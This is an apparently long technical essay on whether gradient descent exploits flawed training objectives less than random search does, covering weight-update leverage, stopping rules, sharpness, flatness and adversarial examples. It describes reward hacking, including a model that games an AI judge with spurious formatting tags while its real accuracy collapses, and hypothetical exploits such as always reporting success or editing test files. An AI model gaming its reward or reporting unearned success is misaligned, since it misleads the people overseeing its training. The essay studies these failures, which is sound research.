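Quintin Pope, an AI alignment researcher, has argued that deep learning largely doesn't push unspecified variables to extreme values. He was responding to a well-known warning, associated with the computer scientist Stuart Russell, that an optimiser tends to do this to any variable its designers forgot to specify. Trained weights mostly stay moderate, apart from a few special kinds, and in the limit of very wide networks the average weight does not move at all. Pope himself called this example mostly irrelevant, and offered it to show that intuitions from classical optimisation are a poor guide.

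He is right about the weights, but that is little evidence about behaviour. Suppose an output is the sum of m weights, each multiplied by 1/√m. Raising each weight by 1/√m then raises the output by 1. That is 0.01 per weight with 10,000 weights, and 0.001 with a million. As the network gets wider, the change needed in each weight shrinks towards zero. *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (2018) describes earlier proofs that networks with very many weights can reach zero training loss while their weights hardly change. A network can therefore fit a flawed score perfectly without any weight becoming extreme. Moreover, the variables in Russell's warning are features of the world, such as how often a power grid's safety system triggers, and moderate weights can produce extreme values of those.

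Measurements on language models support this. In *What a Weight Update Buys*, Shiromani (2026) calculated how much a change in the weights alters a model's predictions of the next token (a word or piece of a word), and divided this by the effect of a random change of the same size. The ratio, called leverage, is 1 if training has no more effect than a random change. The models were mostly open ones with 7 or 8 billion parameters, whose developers had released checkpoints from several stages of training.

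| Stage | Movement, as a share of the weights' total size | Leverage |
|---|---|---|
| Long stretches of pretraining | 37–38% | 0.8–0.95 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 15–16% | 5.4–5.7 |
| Reinforcement learning straight from the base model | 0.06–0.15% | 388–1,508 |
| Preference training (DPO) | about 0.01–0.1% | 378–22,570 |

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. The change in a model's predictions grows with the square of the distance its weights move. With a leverage of 700, meaning 700 times the effect of a random movement of the same size, a movement of 0.1 per cent changes predictions about as much as a random movement of 2.6 per cent. Reward and preference training, the stages where a flawed proxy for human wishes matters most, move the weights least but have by far the largest effect per unit of movement.

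A fall in leverage during training would be a kind of restraint. In Shiromani's own runs, leverage fell during supervised fine-tuning and standard preference training. It stayed roughly level during 150 steps of reinforcement learning on school mathematics, and between steps 200 and 2,600 of a released reinforcement learning run. These figures measure how much predictions change, not whether they improve.

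In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) froze a language model with about 7.6 billion parameters and trained only 13 new numbers, which adjust the frozen weights through fixed random matrices. Reinforcement learning on these 13 numbers (26 bytes) raised the model's accuracy on school mathematics problems from 76 to 91 per cent, while supervised training of the same numbers raised it to 83 per cent. On six mathematics benchmarks, most of them harder, training the 13 numbers raised the average score from 40.3 to 50.1, and training all the weights raised it to 55.2.

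Morris and colleagues think reinforcement learning needs so little capacity because a reward contains few bits of information, nearly all of them relevant to the task. The model probably also had most of the ability it needed already. Both points would apply to learning a loophole. If a model already knows how to edit a test file, a very small update may be enough to make it do so regularly. This experiment rewarded only correct answers, so it did not test that.

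### Why the true reward turns down

The two-weight example is smooth and has no constraints, whereas an agent can't perform an action less than zero per cent of the time. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) explains how such limits can make V rise and then fall, and derives a rule for stopping before it falls.

An agent can be described by how often it takes each action in each situation, counting later actions for less. Its expected reward is then a weighted sum of these frequencies. The frequencies that agents can achieve form a polytope, a solid with flat faces and sharp corners. Training on U moves the agent through this solid in the direction that raises U fastest. The path is a straight line while it stays in the interior, and V rises along it too if the angle between the directions of U and V is less than 90 degrees. When the path reaches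 a face, it turns to follow that face. The new direction still raises U, but it may lower V.

In a simplified version, the solid is a rectangle in which x runs from −1 to 1 and y from −1 to 3. Let U = x + y and V = 2x − y, so their gradients are about 72 degrees apart. Steepest ascent on U from (0, 0) goes diagonally to (1, 1), where U is 2 and V is 1. Since x cannot increase further, the path then follows the edge to the corner at (1, 3), where U has risen to 4 and V has fallen to −1.

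The gain in U for each unit of distance also drops at the turn, from about 1.41 to 1. Karwowski and colleagues proved that this rate never increases along a path of steepest ascent, and their stopping rule relies on it. The developer chooses an angle θ that is at least as large as the angle between the proxy and the true objective, and stops when

gain in U per unit of distance < sin θ × (length of the proxy's reward vector)

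With θ at 72 degrees the threshold in the example is about 1.34, so training stops at (1, 1), the best point on the path. V can't fall before that point for any true objective within the angle θ. The stopping point also has the best worst-case V of any point on the path.

The rule is cautious because it has to work for every objective within that angle. If the true objective were V = 2x + y, only 18 degrees from the proxy, stopping at (1, 1) would give a V of 3, while continuing would give 5. But if θ is too small, the guarantee no longer holds. With θ at 40 degrees, the threshold is 0.91, and training continues to the corner, where the original V is −1.

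Karwowski and colleagues tested this in small simulated environments, such as grids of up to 14 by 14 squares, with randomly chosen true rewards and proxies at various distances from them. V rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of 30,400 cases. The drop tended to be larger when the proxy was further from the true reward and when the agent gave more weight to the future, but the number of possible states made no significant difference. Their stopping rule prevented every drop, but it lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the true reward on average, depending on the kind of environment. In about four-fifths of cases there was no drop to prevent, so stopping early could only lose reward or make no difference.

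These experiments are better evidence about the geometry than about gradient descent on neural networks, because the researchers solved for the agent's behaviour directly instead of counting training steps. They varied optimisation pressure by changing how much randomness the agent's objective encouraged. Applying the rule to a language model would require estimates of θ and the distance moved. The researchers suggest getting these from expert judgements and sampled behaviour. The safe first stretch may also be short for a language model, because a pretrained model already assigns almost no probability to most possible outputs and so starts close to many of the faces.

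### Efficiency, overfitting and when to stop

The machine learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein makes a broader case against efficient optimisation, based on overfitting. A model's score on its training data is a proxy for its performance on new data. Early in training, both improve. Later, only the training score improves, and eventually performance on new data often gets much worse. He calls this the strong version of Goodhart's law, in which optimising a measure effectively enough makes the thing it was supposed to measure worse. If he is right, gradient descent exploits flawed objectives less largely because it is inefficient, and better optimisers will exploit them more.

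Sohl-Dickstein's own illustration complicates this. He fitted models with 4, 10 and 10,000 parameters to the same ten data points. The 4-parameter model approximated the points smoothly but could not match them exactly. The 10-parameter model matched them all but swung wildly between them. The 10,000-parameter model also matched them all but stayed smooth. A model with enough spare capacity can satisfy the proxy without doing anything extreme elsewhere, and he notes that making models larger works surprisingly well against overfitting. But it works because the ten points are correct and only the gaps between them are in doubt. When the score itself rewards the wrong thing, a larger model can fit the wrong thing more exactly.

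The same difference affects early stopping, which Sohl-Dickstein considers the single most effective tool against catastrophic overfitting. Developers set aside some data, measure performance on it during training, and stop when that performance starts to decline. This works because the set-aside data are a fresh sample of the real goal. If developers trained against a flawed reward model and also used it to score fresh examples, the scores would improve steadily while true quality fell. They need a measure that training does not optimise, such as the hidden tests in *SpecBench*. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) argues that watching the proxy is not enough for stopping rules in general, because true reward may start to fall before the proxy levels off.

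Some evidence suggests that stopping training early helps when developers have a signal besides the reward. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) stopped training a 7-billion-parameter language model when a separate detector found signs of reward hacking. The resulting model did substantially better than one trained on the same reward model without this safeguard, and better than one trained with a KL penalty. However, GPT-4 judged the models, so the measure of success was itself a proxy.

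### A budget that grows

A limit on steps helps only while it stays in place, and developers have strong reasons to train for longer when they can afford to. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold every year since 2020. If the number of steps grew at the same rate, any protection from the limit would soon disappear.

The number of training steps grows much more slowly than compute, because developers use most of the extra compute in other ways. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* attributes about a third of the growth in compute to longer training runs, whose duration has been growing about 1.4 times a year. Much of the rest comes from using more and better chips at once, which allows larger models and larger batches. Schaipp (2026), in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*,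 estimated from a large set of training runs that the best batch size grows roughly as the 0.57th power of the amount of data. The number of steps then grows roughly as the 0.43rd power, so 100 times as much data needs only about seven times as many steps.

The distance covered depends on η multiplied by t, so step size matters too. *Deriving Hyperparameter Scaling Laws via Modern Optimization Theory* (2026) finds that at a fixed batch size, the best step size shrinks with the square root of the amount of data. With 100 times the data, a run then takes 100 times as many steps, each a tenth as large, so ηt grows tenfold. In the two-weight example with a as the fast weight, a tenfold increase from 50 steps moves b from 0.05 to 0.39 and lowers V from almost 0 to −0.15. Reaching the bottom row of the table, where the benefit is gone, would take 10,000 times the data. The objection that the budget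 grows is correct, but for pretraining the protection weakens far more slowly than the growth in compute suggests.

Reinforcement learning is different because it started from a small base. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, used only 3.75 per cent as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. A developer could multiply that by ten and still use most of its compute for pretraining. Spending more also improves results. The larger *MiMo-V2.6* model's score on a software engineering benchmark rose steadily with the amount spent, from 58.4 to 72.6 over a reinforcement learning run that cost $2.6 million.

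The number of steps is also a poor measure of how effectively runs like this optimise the proxy, because it leaves out how much data each step uses. Each step of the *MiMo-V2.6* run used around 3 billion tokens. Averaging over so many attempts makes each step follow the slope of the reward more accurately, including the part of the slope that comes from the reward's errors.

Developers face diminishing returns. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* found that pass rates follow a predictable curve that levels off at a ceiling, which depends on the training method. In the two-weight example with a as the fast weight, V falls after U has levelled off. A developer who stopped once further gains became expensive would therefore keep most of V, but one who kept training to gain the last percentage point on a benchmark would lose it.

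## Why gradient descent favours flat regions, and what flatness protects

Even a training run long enough to reach an optimum may not reach the highest one. A large network has many weight settings that score well, and how the score changes around each of them affects where gradient descent ends up. If most exploits are on sharp peaks, where small changes to the weights ruin the score, a search that can't stay on such peaks would avoid most exploits without anyone having to identify them.

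### Steps too large for a sharp peak

On a loss with curvature λ, each step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the distance to the optimum by 1 − ηλ. The distance shrinks only if λ is below 2/η. Above that limit, each step overshoots the optimum and lands further from it than before. The same limit applies to gradient ascent on a peak, where λ measures how sharply the score falls on either side.

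Suppose U has two peaks. The first has height 10 and curvature 50, so the score at a distance d from its top is 10 − 25d². The second has height 5 and curvature 5, so its score is 5 − 2.5d². Argmax picks the taller peak. Gradient ascent with a step size of 0.1 can't stay there, because its curvature is above the limit of 20 for that step size, and each step multiplies the distance from the top by −4. A search that starts 0.01 from the top is 0.64 away after three steps, where the score is below zero. On the lower peak, each step halves the distance, so the search converges to the top.

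With a learning rate of 0.01, the sharpness limit rises to 200 and the search can settle on either peak. Lowering the learning rate therefore removes the protection, and developers usually lower it during a run. A run with 100 times as much data, for which the best learning rate is about a tenth as large, could also settle on peaks ten times as sharp. Starting with a high learning rate may still help if it takes the search into a broad region with no sharp peaks nearby.

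Gradient descent behaves differently on real losses, which are not quadratic. *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026) describes a pattern that researchers reported in 2021 for training that uses all the data at every step. The sharpness, meaning the curvature in the steepest direction, rises steadily to 2/η, where η is the step size, then hovers near that value while the loss continues to fall unevenly. Researchers call this the edge of stability, and according to *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2026), a large part of training takes place there. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) finds that the sharpness rises only when it starts below the level at which it would stabilise. So gradient descent does not generally favour flat regions, and often moves into sharper ones until it reaches the limit set by the step size.

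A recent model called the central flow describes the average path of this process. *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* (2026) explains it as steepest descent with infinitely small steps, confined to the region where the sharpness is at most 2/η. This confinement can greatly change where the path ends. In an example from *Rod Flow* (2026), steepest descent with infinitely small steps reaches a nearby minimum however sharp it is, whereas real gradient descent bounces around until the sharpness has fallen to 2/η.

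The limit is only approximate. *Edge Flow* (2026) reports that the sharpness settles somewhat above 2/η once several directions have reached the edge. When training uses small random batches, the sharpness of the full loss stays below 2/η, and the curvature of each batch's loss along that batch's own gradient reaches the limit instead. *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2026) explains that the curvature of the full loss doesn't determine stability on its own because every step uses a different sampled loss. Evidence from large language models is limited. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (2024) notes that computing a central flow is feasible only for small networks on small datasets.

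### A hidden penalty on steep slopes

Step size also has a gentler effect. With infinitely small steps, steepest descent follows a smooth curve, but each real step is a straight line that leaves the curve slightly. Barrett and Dherin (2020), in *Implicit Gradient Regularization*, worked out where these straight steps lead. To a good approximation, they follow the smooth path of a modified loss:

L(w) + (η/4)‖∇L(w)‖²

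The added term penalises the squared length of the gradient. *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2021) derives the same expression. When the search is raising a score U, it behaves as if it were maximising U − (η/4)‖∇U‖², where η is the step size. With a step size of 0.1, the penalty is 0.025 where the slope is 1 and 2.5 where the slope is 10.

Barrett and Dherin trained image classifiers and found that larger learning rates led to flatter regions and lower test error. Large steps might have helped for some other reason, so they also added the penalty to the loss explicitly. Test accuracy rose again, which suggests that the penalty caused at least part of the benefit.

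This penalty gives little protection once the search has reached an exploit. The gradient is zero at the top of every peak, so the penalty vanishes there, and Barrett and Dherin point out that it does not help gradient descent escape from local minima. It can only make the search less likely to take a steep route there.

The effect may also be absent from much modern training. *On the Implicit Bias of Adam* (2023) repeats the calculation for Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step for each weight separately and that developers have used for most large language models. The corresponding term measures the gradient differently and, in typical conditions, works against reducing it.

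### Drift towards regions with less noise

Developers usually estimate the gradient from a random batch of examples, so each step is noisy. According to *Implicit regularisation in stochastic gradient descent* (2023), a step on a batch implicitly penalises the squared gradient of that batch's loss. The average of these squares equals the square of the average gradient plus the variance of the gradient between batches. At an optimum the average gradient is zero, but the variance remains wherever the batches' gradients differ. This suggests that the penalty favours regions where they agree.

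John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher who posts as johnswentworth (2021), in *SGD's Bias*, reached a similar conclusion by treating training as a random walk. On top of the intended movement down the loss, he found a second drift:

−½ (η/n) ∇ · Var[∇ℓ(w)]

Here n is the batch size, ℓ is the loss on one example, and Var is the variance of the gradient across examples. ∇ · Var measures how that variance changes as the weights move, and the minus sign means that the drift is towards less noise. If the variance for a single weight rises by 1 for every unit the weight increases, then with η = 0.1 and n = 10 the drift is −0.005, which has the same effect as a slope of 0.005 in the loss. With batches of 25,000, the size used in the reinforcement learning of *MiMo-V2.6*, the drift would be −0.000002 at the same learning rate.

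Wentworth's illustration was a grain of pollen in water that is warmer on one side. The grain moves quickly in the warm part until it enters the cool part, where it moves slowly and takes longer to leave. Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, doubted that this works in general. He pointed out that air molecules that get deep into a pile of rocks can't easily get out, yet at a constant temperature the air in the gaps is no denser than in the rest of the room. He also asked whether anyone had experimental evidence for the drift.

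Wentworth replied with a simpler model, a walk along a row of positions in which a move to the left is as likely as a move to the right. If the walk leaves position k at rate r(k), the long-run probabilities p(k) satisfy

p(k) r(k) = p(k−1) r(k−1)

If the walk leaves one position twice as quickly as its neighbour, it therefore spends half as much time there. This holds when the noise depends on where a step starts rather than where it ends, which is true of training because each batch gradient is computed from the current weights. Byrnes found this argument convincing, though Wentworth had no experiments to support it.

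Less noise does not necessarily mean a better V. In a policy gradient whose baseline is the average reward, if an honest method passes the tests 80 per cent of the time, its successful attempts have a weight of 0.2 and its failures a weight of −0.8. If an exploit passes every time, every weight is zero and the noise disappears. The drift towards less noise would therefore favour a completely reliable exploit over a good but imperfect solution.

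### The volume of flat regions

Flat regions also take up more space. If one region is twice as wide as another in each of N directions, its volume is 2^N times as large. The factor is 1,024 for 10 directions and about 10³⁰¹ for 1,000. Wentworth noted that training is therefore more likely to start in a flat region or reach one by chance, even if the optimiser has no bias.

Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, studied Pythia 31M, a language model that is tiny by current standards. They estimated that randomly drawing weights from the distribution used to initialise the model would have about a 1 in 10 to the power of 360 million chance of producing a network that behaves almost identically to the trained one. They also found that networks which fit their training data but do badly on new data occupy smaller regions than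 networks that generalise well.

The strongest claim about volume is that training picks among low-loss parameter settings in proportion to how much space they occupy, weighted by the loss and by the starting distribution. Scherlis and Belrose think this is probably false for real networks, partly because ordinary gradient descent does not sample fairly within a single region. They find it more plausible that volume determines which region training ends up in.

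If gradient descent favours flat regions because they take up more volume, that distinguishes it from exhaustive search but not from random sampling. Guess and check also lands in large regions more often than small ones, and on very simple tasks it generalises about as well as gradient descent. The volume argument is also weaker for reward training, which starts from a trained model and changes its weights by a small fraction of a per cent. If a region full of exploits lies next to the starting point, a much larger region without exploits elsewhere in weight space makes no difference.

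### Broad basins and isolated tricks

The safety argument in *How does gradient descent interact with Goodhart* is about the size of the region from which a search reaches a given optimum. According to the answer with the Mississippi comparison, that region is large for working rockets and small for rockets that spell out a message. Even if convincing messages outnumbered almost-working rockets, this might not matter as long as fewer uphill paths led to the messages. According to the same answer, this advantage should hold mainly when the score is a model of human approval, and much less when it is a hand-written specification.

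Experiments on deliberately bad solutions give the argument some support. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) trained image classifiers on correctly labelled pictures and extra, wrongly labelled ones. The resulting networks fit the correctly labelled pictures but made many mistakes on new ones. Measured on the correctly labelled pictures alone, they usually occupied much smaller regions than normally trained networks, and adding wrong labels equal to about 3 per cent of the dataset was enough to make a noticeable difference. Unlike exploits, however, these bad solutions scored no better than good ones.

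John Maxwell, another participant in the thread, described a case in which gradient ascent could find errors that random sampling would usually miss. If the errors in U form narrow spikes with broad bases, random sampling rarely hits the tip of a spike, but gradient ascent climbs to it from anywhere on the base.

For example, let the possible designs lie on a line 200 units long, with one spike of error that rises at a slope of 2 from a base 10 units wide to a height of 10. A random draw lands within 0.2 of the tip only 0.2 per cent of the time, but it lands somewhere on the base 5 per cent of the time. From there, gradient ascent with a step size of 0.1 moves 0.2 units closer to the tip at each step, then hops back and forth across it, never more than 0.2 away. The search stays there even though the tip is about as sharp as a peak can be, because the steps do not grow as they did on the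 curved peak with height 10. The width of the base determines the outcome here, so a peak that is narrow at the top can still draw in a search from far away.

The rocket example also confuses the space of rocket designs with the space of network weights. A message spelled out in metal becomes unreadable if a few parts move. But when gradient descent trains a network that designs rockets, it searches over the network's weights. A network that has learned to write such messages reliably may still write them after large changes to its weights, just as a language model with slightly altered weights still spells most words correctly.

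### Flat in the proxy, bad in reality

Flatness measures how U responds to changes in the weights and doesn't directly measure V. An exploit such as "always report success" may be simple and also occupy a broad flat region. Suppose a system reports success with probability 1/(1 + e^(−s)), where s is a single weight, and gets a reward of 1 each time it does. At s = 10 the average reward is 0.99995. Lowering s to 9 reduces it only to 0.99988, and raising s increases it slightly. The curvature at s = 10 is about 0.00005, so the stability limit would matter only at a step size above 40,000. A program that actually does the task has to get many things right at once, and changes to its weights could break it in many more ways than they could break the exploit.

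This example is extreme, but the effect is common. Language models turn internal scores into word probabilities with a function of this kind, which levels off near 0 and 1. Once a model performs a behaviour nearly every time, small changes to those scores barely alter how often it does so, whether the behaviour is honest or not.

Another difficulty is that the same behaviour can be flat or sharp depending on how the network represents it. Barrett and Dherin study a model with two weights, a and b, that multiplies its input by ab. If the correct multiple is 1, every point with ab = 1 is a perfect solution, and they all behave identically. For an input of 1, the curvature at such a point is a² + b², which is 2 at (1, 1), about 25 at (5, 0.2) and about 100 at (10, 0.1).

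In 2017, Laurent Dinh and colleagues objected to measures of flatness because multiplying one layer of a network by some factor and dividing the next layer by the same factor can make a minimum as sharp as one likes without changing the network's behaviour. Researchers have since developed measures that correct for this rescaling, but gradient descent itself responds to the uncorrected curvature.

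Gradient descent can leave a sharp point and still keep the behaviour found there, which matters for safety. If it starts at (5, 0.22), next to the sharp solution at (5, 0.2), with a step size of 0.1, the value of ab swings more and more widely for about ten steps. The search then settles near (3.57, 0.28), where the curvature is about 13 and ab is again 1. The curvature limit of 20 has changed the weights but not the behaviour, so if ab = 1 had been an exploit, the model would still have it.

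Fan and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether flat solutions are good ones. They trained networks on different fractions of several datasets, including MNIST, a standard collection of 60,000 images of handwritten digits. They then moved each network's weights in 500 random directions and recorded how far the weights could go before the loss on a small fraction of the data passed a threshold.

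A network trained on only 60 digits occupied a larger and flatter region of the loss on those 60 than a network trained on all 60,000, but it was far less accurate on new digits (67.5 per cent against 97.7 per cent). The pattern was the same on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, where accuracy was 19.7 per cent with the small sample and 52.8 per cent with the full dataset. If U is the loss on the 60 digits and V is accuracy on new digits, both networks do well on U, but the flatter one does much worse on V. A preference for flatness would therefore lead training away from the better network. According to Fan and colleagues, more data helps because it shrinks the regions around flat but poor solutions faster than the regions around good ones.

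Flatness can also decrease while a network improves. In one experiment, researchers trained a small network on arithmetic in which numbers wrap around after 96, like hours on a clock. Between 500 and 5,000 passes through the data, the training loss barely changed and the flat region around the weights shrank steadily, while accuracy on new problems rose greatly. Earlier studies suggest that such networks first memorise answers and later find a simple general method, which in this case was the less flat solution.

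None of this makes sharpness desirable. The networks trained on wrong labels were sharp and performed badly, and Fan and colleagues conclude that most sharp solutions generalise poorly, though a few generalise very well. When only the optimiser's settings change, flatter solutions tend to be better. Johannsen (2026), in *Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, compared small and large batches and found that the steepest curvature differed 11.8-fold and the flatter networks generalised better by 1.61 percentage points. The benefit is real but small for such a large difference in curvature, and it concerns ordinary test accuracy, not a misspecified goal.

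### Training for flatness on purpose

Developers can also seek flat regions deliberately. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) minimises the worst loss within a small distance of the current weights, instead of the loss at those weights. Applied to the two peaks with heights 10 and 5, it compares the lowest score within a chosen radius of each top. At a radius of 0.5, the lower peak scores higher, with 4.375 against 3.75. At a radius of 0.3, the taller peak scores higher, with 7.75 against about 4.8. The radius therefore determines which exploits count as sharp. In the digit experiments, SAM raised accuracy from 67.5 to 67.8 per cent when training used 60 examples, a far smaller gain than more data produced.

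Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues directly tested the connection between flatness and reward hacking in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). They trained small language models by reinforcement learning with an explicit penalty on the squared gradient, and compared this with training under the usual KL penalty and under no penalty.

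| Task and model size | Before RL | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions, 3 billion parameters (win rate) | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| School mathematics, exact check, 1.5 billion (accuracy) | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| School mathematics, AI judge, 0.5 billion (accuracy) | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| School mathematics, AI judge, 1.5 billion (accuracy) | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

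The bottom row has the clearest case of reward hacking. The reward came from another language model, which was given the correct answer and graded each response from 1 to 5. Without a gradient penalty, real accuracy fell from 37.5 to 1.9 per cent. In the same experiment with the smaller model, the judge's scores rose sharply while real accuracy peaked early, and the model wrote excessive brackets and made-up formatting tags, which earned undeserved high scores. The penalty largely prevented reward hacking at both model sizes.

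These results suggest that flatness is a safeguard, but that gradient descent doesn't provide enough of it unaided. The runs with no penalty used ordinary policy gradients, with whatever preference for flat regions those have, and one of them ended far below its starting point. The explicit penalty also added little time. In one set of experiments, it lengthened each weight update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, while generating the model's answers took 7.4 seconds.

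Ackermann and colleagues argue that the penalty works because sharp regions are places where the reward is wrong. If two answers are nearly the same, their true quality should be nearly the same too, so a large difference between their scores must be an error. They prove that the reward model's excess error in predicting preferences is at least

2(σ(K) − σ(Lδ))² × P

where σ is the function 1/(1 + e^(−x)), K is a gap between two scores, Lδ is the most that true quality can differ between answers within a distance δ, and P is how often two sampled answers are that close but have scores more than K apart. If K is 3, Lδ is 0.5 and P is 10 per cent, the excess error is at least 0.02. The proof requires true quality to vary smoothly from one answer to another. That is doubtful in mathematics, where changing a single digit can make a correct answer wrong.

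They also checked the connection in practice on the task of summarising forum posts, with a second reward model as the standard of true quality. Within each stage of training, the gradient spiked and then shrank, and as it shrank, both the sharpness and the reward model's error fell. In the experiments with an AI judge, the gradient grew when reward hacking began. That is weaker evidence that the exploit was a sharp peak, because a model also passes through steep regions on its way to a broad plateau.

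Two other papers offer weaker evidence for the same idea. *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026) trains image generators on a smoothed version of the reward, on the theory that reward hacking, like adversarial examples, exploits sharp regions. It reports less reward hacking, but the evidence is mostly other proxy scores, plus a small human study. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) describes itself as the first use of SAM in the later training of language models. It targets a different problem, the tendency of reinforcement learning to concentrate a model's probability on a narrow set of answers.

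Under this theory, sharp differences in reward between similar answers imply that the reward is wrong, but a flat reward can be wrong too. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their penalty could cause reward hacking if it favoured maxima that are flat but incorrect, and that a small gradient would then misleadingly suggest that training was going well. They did not see this happen and knew of no reward with such a maximum. However, a reward for reporting success, whether or not the work was done, would have one.

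## Gradient descent against random sampling at the same proxy score

Step counts and flatness give reasons to expect restraint from gradient descent, but they don't measure it. A more direct test lets gradient descent and random sampling reach the same U and then compares V. Garrabrant proposed to do this in five steps:

1. Choose a true objective V that gives every point in some space a value. A neural network trained on random data will do.
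2. Make a proxy U, either by adding an error to V or by training a second network to imitate V.
3. Fix a starting distribution μ, which stands for random sampling.
4. Define a local search. It draws a point from μ and then improves the point's U, for instance by taking a number of gradient steps. Call the resulting distribution μ̂.
5. Keep only the points whose U lies in a narrow high band, and compare the average V of the points from μ with that of the points from μ̂.

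In symbols, the last step compares

E[V | y < U < y + ε]

under the two distributions, where y is the bottom of the band and ε its width. Local search usually reaches the band far more often than sampling does, but this makes no difference to the comparison. Only the quality of the points inside the band counts.

### The test by Hubinger and Schmidt-Nielsen

Evan Hubinger and Peter Schmidt-Nielsen wrote code for this experiment at a workshop they attended with Garrabrant. Their points had ten coordinates, each between 0 and 1. V was a network with three hidden layers of ten neurons. They first trained it for 5,000 steps on 1,023 random data points, because untrained networks were very similar to one another and so smooth that a proxy could learn them too easily. The proxy had the same architecture, but they trained it for only 1,000 steps on V's values at 50 random points.

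They then drew a million points uniformly and improved each one with 50 gradient steps on the proxy, using a step size of 0.1. They sorted the random and the improved points into bands of U with a radius of 0.01 and computed the average V of each group in each band. They repeated this ten times and averaged the results. At the same U, the points found by gradient ascent had a lower average V than the random ones, fairly consistently across the bands.

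A second version changed only the proxy's training, so that it had to match V's gradients at the sampled points instead of V's values. Gradient ascent now found points with a higher V than random points with the same U, the reverse of the earlier result.

Two checks support the method. First, the average U of the two groups differed by at most 0.01 within the narrow bands, whereas in a wide band the gradient-found points could have clustered at the upper end and skewed the comparison. Second, when Hubinger and Schmidt-Nielsen replaced gradient ascent with best-of-100 sampling, the difference in V disappeared. This is the expected result because best-of-n selects points only by their U, so at a matched score it is equivalent to random sampling for any n.

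### Why the sign flipped

Write U = V + X, where X is the proxy's error. Sampling responds to the sizes of V and X, whereas gradient ascent responds to their slopes. If V and X are independent and normally distributed, a random point whose U is one unit higher has a V that is higher, on average, by

variance of V / (variance of V + variance of X)

For gradient ascent, suppose that the slopes of V and X are unrelated and stay so along the path. Each unit gained in U then brings a gain in V of about

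‖∇V‖² / (‖∇V‖² + ‖∇X‖²)

The table works this out for two proxies. V has a standard deviation of 1 and a typical slope of 1 in both.

| Proxy's error | Standard deviation | Typical slope | Gain in V per unit of U, sampling | Gain in V per unit of U, gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small but steep | 0.5 | 2 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Large but gradual | 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.94 |

With the small, steep error, random points with U = 3 have an average V of 2.4, while gradient ascent from U = V = 0 arrives at U = 3 with a V of 0.6. With the large, gradual error, the average V is 1.5 for random points and V is 2.8 for gradient ascent.

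A proxy fitted to 50 values in ten dimensions probably has steep errors, because matching values at those points does little to constrain the slopes between them. For example, if V = x and U = x + 0.1 sin(50x), the two never differ by more than 0.1, but U's slope ranges from −4 to 6 while V's is always 1. Training the proxy on gradients removes steep errors but leaves gradual ones.

John Maxwell made the same point about slopes in the discussion of Garrabrant's question, and his case of narrow spikes with broad bases illustrates it at a matched score. Suppose the designs lie on a line with one hill of real quality and one spike of pure error, equally high and both 10 units wide at the base. The hill has a broad top, with 2 units in the highest scoring band, while the spike has only 0.4 units there. Among random points in that band, 2 out of 2.4, or 83 per cent, are good designs. Gradient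 ascent climbs to the top from anywhere on either base, and the bases are equally wide, so only half of the points it brings into the band are good.

Maxwell still expected the gradient-found points to have the higher V if one compared the best n points from each group instead of points with equal scores. Even if the two slopes are unrelated, U's slope correlates with V's, so climbing U raises V on average. A search that starts between two spikes on a hillside of V will also tend to climb the one further up the hill. With the steep proxy in the table, however, gradient ascent improves on its starting point but would have to reach a U of 12 to match the V of a random point that scores 3.

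Ten runs with tiny networks can't establish what happens in general, and the flip shows that the result depends heavily on how the proxy was made. David Manheim tried a similar simulation with random polynomials and could not draw a useful conclusion from it. He was tempted to blame the approach, but admitted that this was motivated reasoning. Still, the two results support the prediction that gradient descent exploits a proxy more than sampling does when the proxy has roughly the right values but the wrong slopes.

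### Search over inputs

Image classifiers are proxies of this kind. In the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini shows a photograph of a tabby cat that a classifier labels correctly with 88 per cent confidence. After a change too small for people to notice, the classifier labels it guacamole with 99 per cent confidence. Attackers find such changes by gradient descent, the same method that trains the network, but they adjust the pixels and keep the weights fixed.

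A simplified classifier shows why sampling almost never finds these changes. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers. Suppose the score for "guacamole" is a weighted sum of them, with weights of equal size c, some positive and some negative. Moving every number by ε in the direction that raises the score adds 3,072 × εc. Moving each number up or down by ε at random typically changes the score by √3,072 × εc, or about 55 × εc. A random change matches the gradient's only if all 3,072 directions are right, which happens about once in 10⁹²⁵ tries.

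Garrabrant's comparison has a clear result here. Most ordinary photographs that a good classifier rates as 99 per cent likely to be guacamole presumably do show guacamole, while the images an attacker reaches by gradient steps still show cats. But the attack is a hard test because the attacker allows only tiny changes, so V can't improve and any gain in U has to be error. The result also depends on the starting distribution μ. If μ consisted of random pixels instead of photographs, the highest-scoring samples would be meaningless too.

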